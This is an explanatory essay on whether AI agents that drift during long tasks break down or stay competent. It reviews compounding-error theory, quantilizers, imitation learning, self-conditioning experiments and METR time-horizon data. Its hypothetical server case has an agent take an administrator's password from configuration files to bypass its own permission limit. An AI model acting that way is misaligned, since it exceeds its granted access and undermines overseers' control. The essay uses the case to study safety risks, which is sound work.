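# Whether AI agents that go off course in long tasks break down or stay competent

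## The worry about long runs and the optimist reply

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly takes an action, such as running a command or opening a web page, and reads the result to choose the next one, until it finishes the task or something stops it. One attempt at a long programming or research task can take hundreds or thousands of actions. AI safety researchers disagree about what happens when such an attempt goes off course. Some expect the agent to break down before it does anything serious. Others expect that agents, as they become more reliable, will stay competent while doing things nobody asked for or foresaw.

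A run is one attempt by an agent at a task, from first action to last (technical papers often call it a "trajectory"). A policy is the rule that links what the agent has seen so far to its next action. For a language model, the rule gives probabilities, so two runs that begin alike can end differently. Training shapes the policy on a finite collection of situations, and an agent is off-distribution when it meets situations unlike those. Drift can mean gradually moving away from familiar situations or from the instructed goal, and the second is usually called goal drift. Either can happen without the other. An agent may pursue exactly what its user asked for in a setting that training didn't cover, or slip into another goal while using familiar office software. The worry about long runs starts with drift into unfamiliar situations.

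### Two calculations behind the worry

Suppose an agent has a 99% chance of acting typically at each step, given that all its earlier actions were typical. The chance that all 1,000 actions in a run are typical is then 0.99^1000, which is about 0.00004, or one run in 23,000.

Taken alone, the figure is less alarming than it looks. A thousand-action run by a competent person who does something odd one time in a hundred also contains about ten odd actions, and training data from such people would contain them too. The worry is stronger because of feedback, since each action changes the state from which the agent must choose the next. *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026), a paper on compressing the record that an agent keeps of its own work, bounds this effect. It compares a policy that has the full record with one that has the compressed record. If the probabilities they give to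 any set of next actions differ by at most ε at each step, their runs can be paired so that they agree throughout with probability at least the product of (1 − ε) over all steps. For ε = 0.01, that guarantees agreement in at least 37% of 100-step runs, but in almost none of 1,000 steps. The theorem compares two policies and doesn't measure how typical an action is, but the bound has the same form as the earlier figure. More reassuringly, the theorem also shows that the two policies' average final scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, can differ by no more than the sum of the ε's, so a difference of 0.0001 per step shifts the average by at most 0.1 over 1,000 steps.

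A sharper version of the worry comes from work on quantilizers. An agent that always picks the highest-scoring action can choose an extreme one that scores well only because the score leaves something out. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, proposed quantilizers as an alternative. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes a quantilizer as starting from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as actions weighted by how likely a human is to take them. The quantilizer ranks these actions by expected score, keeps the top fraction q and picks one of them at random. With q = 0.1, it picks from the top 10%.

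The safety argument is short. Discarding the rest of the distribution scales up the actions that remain, and Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was before. Write D(a) for the ordinary probability of action a, Q(a) for the quantilizer's, and c(a) for the harm the action does, which cannot be negative. Then

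Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q)·c(a) = (1/q) · Σ D(a)·c(a).

A quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of ordinary behaviour, no matter what the score leaves out. This guarantee depends on the condition on c. Carey shows that if hidden effects can be unboundedly good as well as unboundedly bad, the quantilizer loses its guarantee and only plain imitation keeps one. *When to use quantilization*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests that fully general, autonomous tasks can have such effects.

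Even where the condition holds, the bound covers only a single choice. Carey points out that applying it to a problem with many steps requires treating a whole policy as one "action". The agent then draws once from the best fraction of policies, and the factor stays at 1/q however long the run. If the agent instead draws afresh at every step, the factors multiply, and over T choices the bound weakens to (1/q)^T, which is about a million for q = 0.5 and T = 20. According to an answer to *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?*, a question on the same forum, an agent that takes a hundred actions in a row, each at the 99th percentile, has not thereby chosen a policy at the 99th percentile, and the results quickly go off-distribution.

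*SPoRt* (2025), a paper on certified safety in reinforcement learning (training by reward), derives the same growth in a more general setting. If a new policy is never more than α times as likely as a base policy to take any action, the bound on its chance of breaking a safety rule during T steps is α^T times the base policy's bound. Setting α to 1/q gives the quantilizer figure. *SPoRt* therefore recommends its advance bound for problems with few steps.

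A factor of a million weakens the guarantee, but it does not mean that harm will become a million times likelier. If ordinary runs break a rule once in a billion times, the quantilizer still breaks it at most about once in a thousand. If ordinary runs break it once in ten thousand times, the bound exceeds 1 and rules out nothing, though the true rate might still be zero. The amount of harm depends on which actions make up the harmful runs. With q = 0.5, a run of 20 actions becomes a million times likelier only if every action is in the better-scoring half at its step, and a single action from the worse half reduces the run's probability to zero. Step-by-step selection therefore removes clumsy routes to harm and favours those on which each action looks useful.

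Language-model agents are not strictly quantilizers, but they are similar enough to be worth comparing. The post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* points out that one can build a quantilizer from a text-generating model of human behaviour by sampling several outputs and keeping the best. It argues that the more this selection adds to the model's power, the weaker the safety guarantee becomes.

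### The four premises of the reply

Both calculations concern where a run may go. They leave open whether the agent can still do anything effective once it gets there, and the optimist reply begins at that gap. It has four premises:

1. Errors build up over a run.
2. Competence falls in unfamiliar situations.
3. Drift therefore ends in breakdown, the loss of effective action within a run: the agent loops, stalls, stops early or acts to no purpose.
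4. A broken-down agent does little harm.

No single text seems to argue for all four premises, and it would be unfair to attribute the whole argument to anyone who defends part of it. The first premise has the most support. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of agent security, explains that small deviations accumulate because an agent bases later decisions on its own flawed intermediate results. But the survey draws the opposite conclusion from the optimist, since it predicts "qualitatively different, often unsafe outcomes". *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, treats the premise more cautiously, calling the independent compounding of errors "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". It reports that runs tend to end up either fine or catastrophically derailed, and that researchers cannot yet reliably predict the trigger. That pattern fits the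 third premise up to a point, although "derailed" could describe a stuck agent as well as one that is actively doing damage.

The second premise has roots in the theory of compounding error, which researchers have used since 2010 to study how systems trained by imitation perform in situations their demonstrations didn't cover. The fourth seems to be mostly assumed without argument. It is easier to accept for an agent repeating a failed search than for one with permission to delete things.

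The optimist reply is easy to confuse with the argument in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, where Cohen and Hutter contend that an advanced system trained to imitate humans would very likely not cause human extinction. They observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept extinction if they had it, so a system that took control and let humanity die out would be an extremely poor imitation of any human. Their argument relies on the system staying close to human behaviour, whereas the optimist reply accepts that the agent strays and relies on it losing competence afterwards. Better imitation strengthens Cohen and Hutter's case but may well weaken the optimist reply.

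### Why novelty does not settle the matter

The worry and the reply both multiply a 99% chance per action over 1,000 actions. The result, 0.99^1000, is the chance that a run stays on familiar ground if 99% is the chance that each action is typical, or the chance that it contains no mistake if 99% is the chance that each action is correct. The optimist assumes that leaving familiar ground and making mistakes go together. The counter-claim, aimed at the second and third premises, is that an unusual action need not be an error and an agent may handle a new situation perfectly well. Breakdowns would then limit how far agents drift, and greater reliability would remove that limit. An agent with a 1% chance of breaking down at each step reaches its thousandth step in 0.004% of runs, but with a 0.1% chance it gets there in 37% of runs. Unless drift also slows down, many more runs will reach situations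 nobody planned for with the agent still working.

An agent can stay competent in an unfamiliar state because the state may be new as a whole while every local step in it is familiar. Suppose an agent has 50 familiar actions to choose from at each of 20 steps. There are about 10^34 possible sequences, and no training set could contain more than a tiny fraction of them. Nearly every long run is therefore new as a whole, including the ones that succeed. If this kind of novelty made agents incompetent, they would fail at any task longer than a few steps.

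In a hypothetical case, a firm asks an agent to free disk space on a server so that the nightly backup can run. The delete command fails because the agent's account lacks permission. The agent searches the configuration files, finds an administrator's password, logs in with it, deletes some old logs and checks that the backup has run. Its training included many examples of reading configuration files, logging in and deleting logs. It may have included none in which an agent combined these steps to get around a limit on its own account, but combining them doesn't make any of the steps harder.

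*The Horizon Gap* describes one way long runs might produce this split. Agents on long tasks often work from a compressed record of earlier events. A compression method designed to keep what the task needs may drop a safety constraint that never comes up until the agent violates it, leaving the agent with its skills but without the constraint.

The second premise can still be true in some cases. When a tool returns garbled output, or the agent's own earlier mistakes fill the text it is working from, the local step itself is unfamiliar, and there is good reason to expect worse choices. *LLM agents security duality* mostly describes accumulation of this kind. Only measurement can show which kind of novelty long runs mostly produce.

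### Four ways a drifting run can go

The server case can end in at least four ways. In a recovery, the agent notices that something has gone wrong and undoes it or works around it within its instructions, perhaps by deleting temporary files that its own account controls. In a harmless breakdown, it repeats the failed command until its budget runs out. In a damaging breakdown, its actions make no more sense but have larger effects, as when it loses track of its current directory and deletes the backups it was supposed to make room for. In coherent novelty, the agent does something that nobody instructed or foresaw but that is effective and organised over many steps, such as taking the administrator's password.

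The third premise leaves out recovery and coherent novelty, and the fourth leaves out the damaging breakdown. Recovery helps safety by keeping agents on task, but the same ability to notice a failed step and find another way can also keep an agent effective after it has stopped following its instructions. Coherent novelty is not necessarily harmful. For example, the administrator would welcome an agent that stays within its permissions and frees the space by a method the administrator had not thought of.

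### What "incoherent" can mean

Much of the dispute involves the word "incoherent", which writers use in different ways. It can mean breakdown within a run, as when the agent repeats its failed command. It can also mean variation between runs, as when an agent given the same server task twenty times deletes temporary files in some runs, gives up in others and takes the password in the rest. Error-incoherence measures this variation as the share of a model's error that comes from differences between repeated attempts rather than from a consistent bias. It is central to the "hot mess" papers on whether AI failures vary between attempts or repeat. Other writers mean the lack of a stable goal, as when an agent protects the backups under one wording of the request and sacrifices them under another. Sometimes the word just means a high error rate.

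An agent can easily have one of these properties without the others. An agent that loops on the same command in all twenty runs breaks down every time, but its error-incoherence is zero because its runs do not vary. An agent that takes the password in all twenty runs also scores zero, though it works effectively in every one. An agent whose goal changes with the wording of the request may still pursue each goal with skill, and one that errs in 40% of its runs may make the same well-executed mistake each time it errs. The optimist's third premise requires breakdown within a run, which a finding of incoherence in any other sense does not establish.

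## 2010 to 2025: how small errors add up, and when they do not

The first premise of the optimist reply, that errors build up over a run, comes from imitation learning, in which a system learns a task by copying an expert's recorded demonstrations. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, treats each moment of a demonstration as a separate example and trains a policy to choose the action the expert chose. The first stage of training a language model works in much the same way, with human text as the demonstration and the next word as the action.

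### How a copied policy can lose eT² steps

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analysed a weakness of this method. A policy's actions affect which situations it meets next, but its training examples all come from situations the expert reached. A good driver stays near the middle of the road, so recordings of her driving rarely show how to steer back from the verge. A policy that has copied her well may still steer slightly wide, reach the verge and have no example to follow.

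Suppose the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and let e be the chance that the copied policy would choose differently, averaged over the steps of the expert's runs. In a run of T steps, the policy does exactly what the expert would have done until its first mistake, and so meets the same situations. The chance that it makes a first mistake during the run is therefore at most eT. After that, it may be in situations where e no longer describes its error rate, and at worst it gets every remaining step wrong. Since a run can contain at most T mistakes, the expected number of mistakes is at most eT × T, or eT².

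For e = 0.01 and T = 100, eT² is 100, so the bound allows the policy to get every step wrong. A direct calculation gives a lower average, about 37 mistakes in 100 steps, if the policy has a 1% chance of slipping at each step and gets everything wrong from its first slip onwards. Under the same assumptions, a 10-step run averages about 0.5 mistakes, so a run ten times as long contains about seventy times as many. If slips had no effect on later steps, the policy would average only one mistake in 100 steps.

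Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a milder example from Kääriäinen, in which a system predicts each item of a sequence from the one before it. The expected number of mistakes is

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2e)^(T+1))/(4e) + 1/2,

which comes to about 29 for the same e and T. The formula fits a string of two symbols in which each slip reverses all later outputs until another slip happens to reverse them back. Even with such lucky corrections, a 1% error rate leaves more than a quarter of the outputs wrong.

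### Training on the learner's own mistakes

Ross and his co-authors proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The learner starts by copying the expert's demonstrations. It then acts for itself while the expert labels each situation it reaches with the right action. The learner trains again on all the data collected so far, including the newly labelled situations, and the cycle repeats. In the driving example, when the learner wanders onto the verge, the expert shows it how to get back.

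The training data now include situations caused by the learner's own errors, so e can be its error rate in its own runs. Ross and colleagues prove that the extra cost is then at most uTe, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right afterwards. If the cost counts only disagreements with the expert, u is at most 1, and a 1% error rate over 100 steps adds at most one point. If a wrong action adds up to five points before the expert is back on course, the bound is five. If a wrong action can ruin the rest of the run even with the expert in charge, u is about as large as T and the bound is again eT². DAgger therefore helps most in tasks where recovery is possible.

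DAgger needs an expert who is available to label whatever situations the learner gets into, and the number of training rounds in its guarantee grows roughly with uT. The new e may also be higher than the old one, because the policy has to cope with a wider range of situations. In tests on a kart-racing game and on Super Mario Bros., DAgger did better than earlier methods. Reinforcement learning similarly gives language models practice in situations that their own earlier outputs created, but the model receives a score for the result instead of labels from an expert.

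### When the horizon penalty disappears

The eT² bound takes the error rate as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, instead asked how well a cloned policy performs after training on n demonstrations. They found that the task's length, or horizon, can matter much less than the older theory suggested.

Their strongest result has several conditions. Training must use the logarithmic loss, the standard penalty in language-model training, which grows as the policy gives less probability to what the expert did. The policy must use the same parameters at every step. The set of policies it could learn, written Π, must include the expert's own policy, and the expert must always act the same way in the same situation. With probability at least 1 − δ, the copy then falls short of the expert's expected reward by at most

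8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n,

where R is the largest possible total reward and |Π| is the number of policies in the set. The number of steps doesn't appear. If a task pays one point for success and nothing for failure, R is 1 and length drops out completely. If it pays up to a point per step, R equals T and the shortfall grows in proportion to T, not T². A policy with separate parameters for each step gets an extra factor of T in both cases.

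The proof compares whole runs. The learner's and expert's runs are identical until they first disagree, so the chance of any disagreement is the same whichever of them is acting. Training limits this chance directly, so there is no need to estimate it as eT. If the learner disagrees with the expert at least once in 5% of 100-step runs, it can lose at most all the points in those runs, or five points per run on average.

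Foster and his colleagues tested the prediction with a simulated walking robot, in runs of 50 to 500 steps, and with the Atari game BeamRider, in runs of 50 to 300 steps. With rewards rescaled for length, the gap between the copy and the expert did not grow in longer runs. In simplified language generation tests, performance was also largely independent of length, though the results were less clear-cut.

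Language models don't meet all the conditions, because people who write text or fix servers do not always do the same thing in the same situation. When experts vary in this way and the task gives a reward at every step, the number of demonstrations needed can provably grow with T², even if the learner can question the expert as it goes. The number grows only in proportion to T if no single action changes the expected outcome by much, which is again a condition about recovery.

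The learner may also be unable to represent what the expert does. In *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out that a robot often has different sensors or a different body from the human it copies. Some mistakes are then unavoidable, and the robot needs to interact with its environment to learn how to limit them. An agent could face a similar problem if it learns from written records that leave out knowledge an engineer acted on. Today's agents may still carry a quadratic penalty, even though Foster and his co-authors showed that imitation need not.

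### LeCun's formula and its assumptions

In 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, applied the worry about compounding errors to language models in general. These models are autoregressive, meaning that they produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each based on the tokens before it. Suppose each token has a chance e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)^n. If e is 0.01, this probability is 37% for 100 tokens and 0.004% for 1,000. LeCun argued that training could make e smaller but could not stop the probability from falling as answers get longer. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* describes slides in which he also concluded that such models are not controllable.

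*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) accepts the mathematics but questions the formula's assumptions that e is the same at every position, that errors are independent, and that an answer stays wrong once it goes wrong. LeCun seems to have had doubts about independence too. He called it a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, according to Sawtell-Rickson's *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (2025).

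The constant rate is the easiest assumption to reject at the level of tokens. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that only about 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context or involve a real decision. Grammar and the preceding text largely determine the rest, and these become easier to predict as the context grows. The authors replace the single error rate with two:

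P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k · (1 − e_non)^(n−k),

where k is the number of key tokens. If a 1,000-token answer has 90 key tokens with a 1% error rate each, and the others are always right, the whole answer is correct 40% of the time.

This is a large improvement on 0.004%, but whether the decline is still exponential depends on how k grows. If the number of decisions stays fixed as the answer gets longer, accuracy eventually stops falling. If k grows with the square root of n, accuracy falls more slowly than an exponential. If 9% of tokens are key at every length, the decline is still exponential, but about eleven times slower. Arbuzov and his co-authors expect k to grow more slowly than n, yet the main measurement they cite is a share, about 9% of the tokens in natural text. They acknowledge that nobody has measured k and both error rates together on one benchmark. Their argument is good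 evidence against counting every token equally. It is less reassuring about agents, because a run ten times as long may well contain ten times as many real decisions.

The assumption that errors are independent also fails, which can make long outputs more or less reliable than the formula predicts. Suppose that 1% of all steps in a set of 100-step runs are wrong. If the errors are independent, about 37% of the runs contain none. If the errors instead fill every step of one run in a hundred, 99% of the runs contain none. Arbuzov and colleagues think that errors tend to cluster, because a model that makes a wrong choice at a key token goes on to write a fluent continuation of the wrong answer.

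On repetitive tasks, however, dependence between errors seems to make things worse. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the share of completely correct outputs drops sharply once a model has to produce somewhere between 10 and 300 items. These lengths are far below what the models can take in, so lack of room is unlikely to be the main cause. A statistical model in which errors at different positions affect one another reproduces the drop, and without those links it gives LeCun's exponential curve. The statistical model describes the pattern more than it explains the cause, since it lets later errors affect earlier ones, which cannot happen when a language model writes.

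Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, argue that small inaccuracies in attention, which a model uses to draw on earlier text, add up until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong token. Their two-parameter formula closely matched the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on a range of long, repetitive tasks, with some exceptions. There is also evidence that an agent's risk of failure depends on its earlier steps. *The Horizon Gap* cites a study of coding agents in which runs that later failed showed measurable signs of trouble beforehand, which would not happen if every step carried the same risk regardless of what came before.

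### What recovery changes

The assumption that errors are permanent makes the biggest difference for agents. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026), for example, still defends it, describing an early error as something that the model itself cannot roll back. That is true of tokens, which ordinary text generation cannot delete, but the model can write that the previous line was wrong and continue from a corrected one. An agent can also restore a file from a backup or run a failed test again.

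A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose an agent that is on track has a 1% chance of going off track at each step, and an agent that is off track has a 20% chance of recovering. Let x be the share of runs that are off track at some step. At the next step the share is

0.8x + 0.01(1 − x).

The share of runs that are off track, x, stops changing when as many runs go off track at each step as return. With a 1% chance of going off track and a 20% chance of recovering at each step, this happens when 0.01(1 − x) = 0.2x, so x = 0.01/0.21, or about 4.8%. Starting from zero, the share reaches 4.3% after ten steps and barely changes after that. An agent with these chances is therefore off track about 5% of the time, however long the run. Without recovery, 63% of runs would be off track after 100 steps and almost all of them after 1,000.

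A 1,000-step run still goes off track between nine and ten times on average, for about five steps each time. Recovering doesn't undo those errors, so the agent fails if every step must be correct, as when each one sends a payment. In most programming tasks, however, only the final state matters, and the agent is on track at the end about 95% of the time.

Some mistakes also cannot be undone, such as deleting the only copy of a file. If one slip in a hundred were permanent, about 9% of runs would be lost within 1,000 steps and 61% within 10,000. The share of surviving runs would again decline exponentially, but about a hundred times more slowly than if every slip were permanent. LeCun's formula is therefore close to correct for agents if e stands for the chance of an unrecoverable error. That chance depends on the agent's tools and backups as well as on the model.

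### Measuring execution with a running sum

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, designed an experiment to measure errors in long tasks directly. To test execution, the carrying out of a plan, separately from planning and knowledge, they gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received one or more of the words, looked up their numbers, added them to a running total and reported the result. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the total after both is 57.

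The authors begin with a formula for how long a model can keep this up. If each step is correct with probability p, a task of H steps succeeds with probability p^H. Setting this equal to a required success rate s and solving for H gives

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

At a 50% success rate, the horizon is 69 steps if each step is 99% accurate and 693 steps if each is 99.9% accurate. Raising per-step accuracy by less than one percentage point therefore makes the horizon ten times as long. Requiring 80% success shortens the horizons to about 22 and 223 steps, but the ratio stays the same.

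This is LeCun's formula rearranged, and it depends on the same assumptions, which Sinha and his co-authors adopt only for the calculation. They hold the success rate fixed and let the model improve, whereas LeCun held the error rate fixed and let the output get longer. The rearranged formula predicts that small gains on short tasks lead to rapid progress on long ones.

The experiments showed that execution is harder than it looks. In the simplest version, each turn supplied one word and the model had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first step, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, it would not have reached that failure rate until turn 69. The models made almost no errors when they only looked up numbers or only added pairs of them,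 so the difficulty was mainly in keeping a running total while doing both. Within each of the two model families, larger models lasted many more turns, although the task required no extra knowledge.

### Self-conditioning

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. Two possible reasons were the growing length of the text the model had to work from and the growing number of its own mistakes in that text. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, a chosen share of which were wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model had updated the previous total properly, even if that total was wrong.

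Even when the history contained no errors, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which showed that length itself had an effect. When the researchers injected more errors, accuracy fell further. They call this second effect self-conditioning, meaning that a model becomes more likely to make mistakes when its context contains its own earlier ones. This is plausibly because language models learn to produce likely continuations, and the most likely continuation of a record full of errors contains more errors.

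Making the models larger solved only one of the problems. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct, but their accuracy declined as the share of injected errors in that history rose.

Self-conditioning matters in long runs mainly because it makes recovery less likely. It requires an earlier mistake, so it cannot cause a model's first one. In the recovery calculation above, lowering the chance of getting back on track from 20% to 2% would raise the share of time off track from about 5% to 33%. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a simple equation for how errors grow. If each earlier error adds a fixed amount to the risk of later ones, the chance of failing at step t is roughly q(1 + c)^(t−1), where q is the chance with a clean history and c is the strength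 of the effect. With q = 0.01 and c = 0.02, the chance rises from 1% at the first step to about 7% at step 100. The paper does not fit these parameters to data, so the equation only illustrates the mechanism.

The result changed when Sinha and colleagues tested reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing before answering. With reasoning switched on, the accuracy of Qwen3 models at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in their history was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to produce correct answers and not just likely continuations. Or the models may have approached each turn afresh because the software removed their earlier reasoning from the record. The experiment doesn't settle which explanation is right, and it covers only one family of reasoning models.

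Simpler remedies worked less well. Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect. Telling Gemma 3 models to check their earlier totals at each turn improved their accuracy at first, but the checking used up the available context and accuracy then collapsed sooner. Deleting all but the most recent turns did help, because the latest total is all the model needs from its history in this task. An agent on a real task may also need an instruction from the beginning of the run.

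Another test in the same paper measured how many steps a model could carry out in a single turn while giving the correct sum at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude Sonnet 4 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Large models that answered without written reasoning managed no more than about six. If the formula for H holds, GPT-5's result implies about one error in 10,000 steps and Claude Sonnet 4's about one in 2,000. These results are for 2025 models and are based on 20 to 50 runs for each leading model. Because a system could in principle add up a list in parallel instead of step by step, the paper also includes a test with chains of matrix multiplications, which showed a similar pattern.

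A running sum is much simpler than the work agents do. It has one correct action at each step, and counting error-free steps doesn't measure whether a model notices and repairs its mistakes. Sinha and his co-authors also reviewed annotated failures from three agent benchmarks by hand and judged that between 20% and 48% of them resembled self-conditioning. The effect therefore probably also occurs outside the laboratory task, though such judgements are subjective and the figures don't measure how often reasoning models escape it.

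### Which parts of the first premise survive

Errors build up when a wrong action leads to situations that the policy handles badly and the agent has no reliable way to recover. Self-conditioning is direct evidence of this in language models, and sudden drops in accuracy on repetitive tasks show that the decline can be faster than the simple formula predicts. A fixed chance of an unrecoverable error at each step will also end almost any run that goes on long enough.

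Accumulating errors do not set a fixed limit on how far an agent can get, because training a model on its own mistakes and giving agents ways to undo their actions can both lower the rate of unrecoverable errors. How much these errors hold an agent back therefore depends on the model, its training and the task. Anyone who relies on the first premise for safety has to know how strong this effect is for the agent in question.

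Even a strong brake of this kind acts only on departures that make later steps harder. In the running sum, a wrong total is useless as an answer and can lead to more wrong totals. Taking the administrator's password, as the agent does in the server case, would also count as a mistake in DAgger's e. But the eT² calculation only allows for the possibility that one mistake leads to many others, and nothing in the server case means that it must.

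## 2025 to 2026: how success falls as tasks get longer

Self-conditioning and unrecoverable mistakes could stop an agent after ten steps or after ten thousand. To find the limit, researchers measure how often agents finish tasks of different lengths. The most widely used measurements come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that reports each agent's time horizon. An agent's time horizon is the length of tasks, measured by how long they take skilled humans, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

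### How METR measures a time horizon

METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, and asks skilled people to attempt them. A task's length is the average time of the successful attempts. One task calls for a program that matches payments across currencies and time zones without processing any of them twice. Human experts needed 23 hours and 37 minutes on average, according to *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), an essay in cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's newsletter. The essay rejects METR's way of measuring progress but praises the care that went into the tasks.

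Agents then attempt the same tasks, and software scores each run as a success or a failure. To these results METR fits a logistic curve, which looks like a flattened S when task length is on a logarithmic scale. If T is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success declines, an agent completes a task of length t with probability

1 / (1 + (t/T)^β).

The success rate is 50% when t = T and 80% when (t/T)^β = 1/4. If β is 1, the 80% horizon is therefore a quarter of the 50% horizon. METR's original results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model it tested in early 2025, fit that case closely, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes.

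The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons can be much wider. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model's 50% horizon as 4 hours and 49 minutes but its 80% horizon as only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. An agent with a 50% horizon of almost five hours may still fail one in five half-hour tasks.

These times describe the length of the task, not how long the agent takes to do it. An agent with a four-hour horizon might finish a four-hour task in ten minutes or take all night.

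### Ord's half-life

A 16-hour task might seem to be just one eight-hour task after another, so it is not obvious why an agent that can do the shorter one should fail at the longer. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple answer. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in human working time, however far it has already got. The chance of failing in the next unit of a task, given no failure so far, is called the hazard rate. If it is constant, the probability of success is

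0.5^(t/T).

The 50% horizon T is then a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The model also predicts that the 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about one-seventieth of it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio of 80% horizon to 50% horizon was 0.25, which was close enough to 0.32 to fit the model, given the noise in the data.

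This is LeCun's formula with minutes of human work in place of tokens. Such a curve is to be expected if a task consists of many small parts and failing any one ruins the whole. Ord found that his curve fitted METR's data roughly as well as the logistic curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. He took the fit as indirect evidence that agents were not very good at recovering from their mistakes.

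In METR's data, people's success rate fell more slowly with task length than a constant hazard would predict. They succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. A constant hazard would have reduced that to about 6% at 12 hours, but their success rate was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier failures. He also pointed out that METR had pooled people of different abilities, which would produce a slower decline even if each person had a constant hazard.

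### A hazard that falls with length

Ord gave up the constant hazard for agents in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* he accepted a new analysis of METR's data by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a Weibull distribution, the standard next step up in survival analysis. Written in terms of the 50% horizon, its formula is

0.5^((t/T)^k).

The extra number, k, is called the shape. When k is 1, the hazard is constant and the formula is Ord's original one. When k is above 1, the hazard rises with time, as it does for ageing machines, and when k is below 1, it falls. Hamilton found values significantly below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and a value of about 0.37 for people. At k = 0.6, the hazard an hour into a task is about a fifth of what it was after one minute.

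An agent with a one-hour horizon and a constant hazard would succeed on 0.5^4, or 6%, of four-hour tasks. With k = 0.6, the exponent is 4^0.6, or about 2.3, and the success rate rises to 20%. A person with the same horizon and a k of 0.37 would succeed 31% of the time. The order is reversed on tasks shorter than an hour, because all three curves pass through 50% at one hour and those with a lower k fall faster at first.

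| Curve for an agent with a one-hour horizon | 99% horizon | 6-minute task | 4-hour task | 16-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 52 seconds | 93% | 6% | 0.002% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 3 seconds | 84% | 20% | 3% |
| Logistic, β = 1 | 36 seconds | 91% | 20% | 6% |

METR's logistic curve fitted the data slightly better than Hamilton's Weibull curve. The two are hard to tell apart for tasks of medium length but differ a great deal for very short and very long tasks, where there are few results to test them. For METR's agents, Ord reports that the Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon at one-twentieth of the logistic estimate. He slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain.

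The long end of the curve matters more for the optimist reply. If a company starts 100,000 runs on 16-hour tasks with this one-hour agent, a constant hazard predicts one or two successes, the Weibull curve about 2,600, and the logistic curve about 5,900. Someone who relies on breakdown for safety therefore needs to know the shape of the curve well beyond the horizon, which is hard to infer from the average agent's 50% point.

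Hamilton also found that k had hardly changed as models improved. Newer models fail less often because their hazard is lower at every task length, but the way their success declines has not become more like people's. Claude Opus 4.5 complicates this conclusion because the wide gap between its 50% and 80% horizons had led Ord to expect a lower, more human k, yet the estimate was close to those of other agents. This puzzled Ord, who suspected that there was too little data on any one model.

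### Why the hazard can fall while errors breed errors

A falling hazard rate seems to conflict with self-conditioning. If earlier errors make later ones more likely, an agent's risk of failure should be higher in the fourth hour of a task than in the first.

The conflict is weaker than it looks, because METR's curve compares tasks of different lengths, based only on whether the agent succeeded, and does not follow individual runs. Agents fail four-hour tasks less often than their record on one-hour tasks would suggest, but this doesn't show that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works.

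The difference may arise partly because tasks of the same length are not equally hard. Ord had already raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper. If each task has its own constant hazard, averaging over easy and hard tasks produces a curve whose hazard falls, because the attempts that survive longest are mostly on easy tasks.

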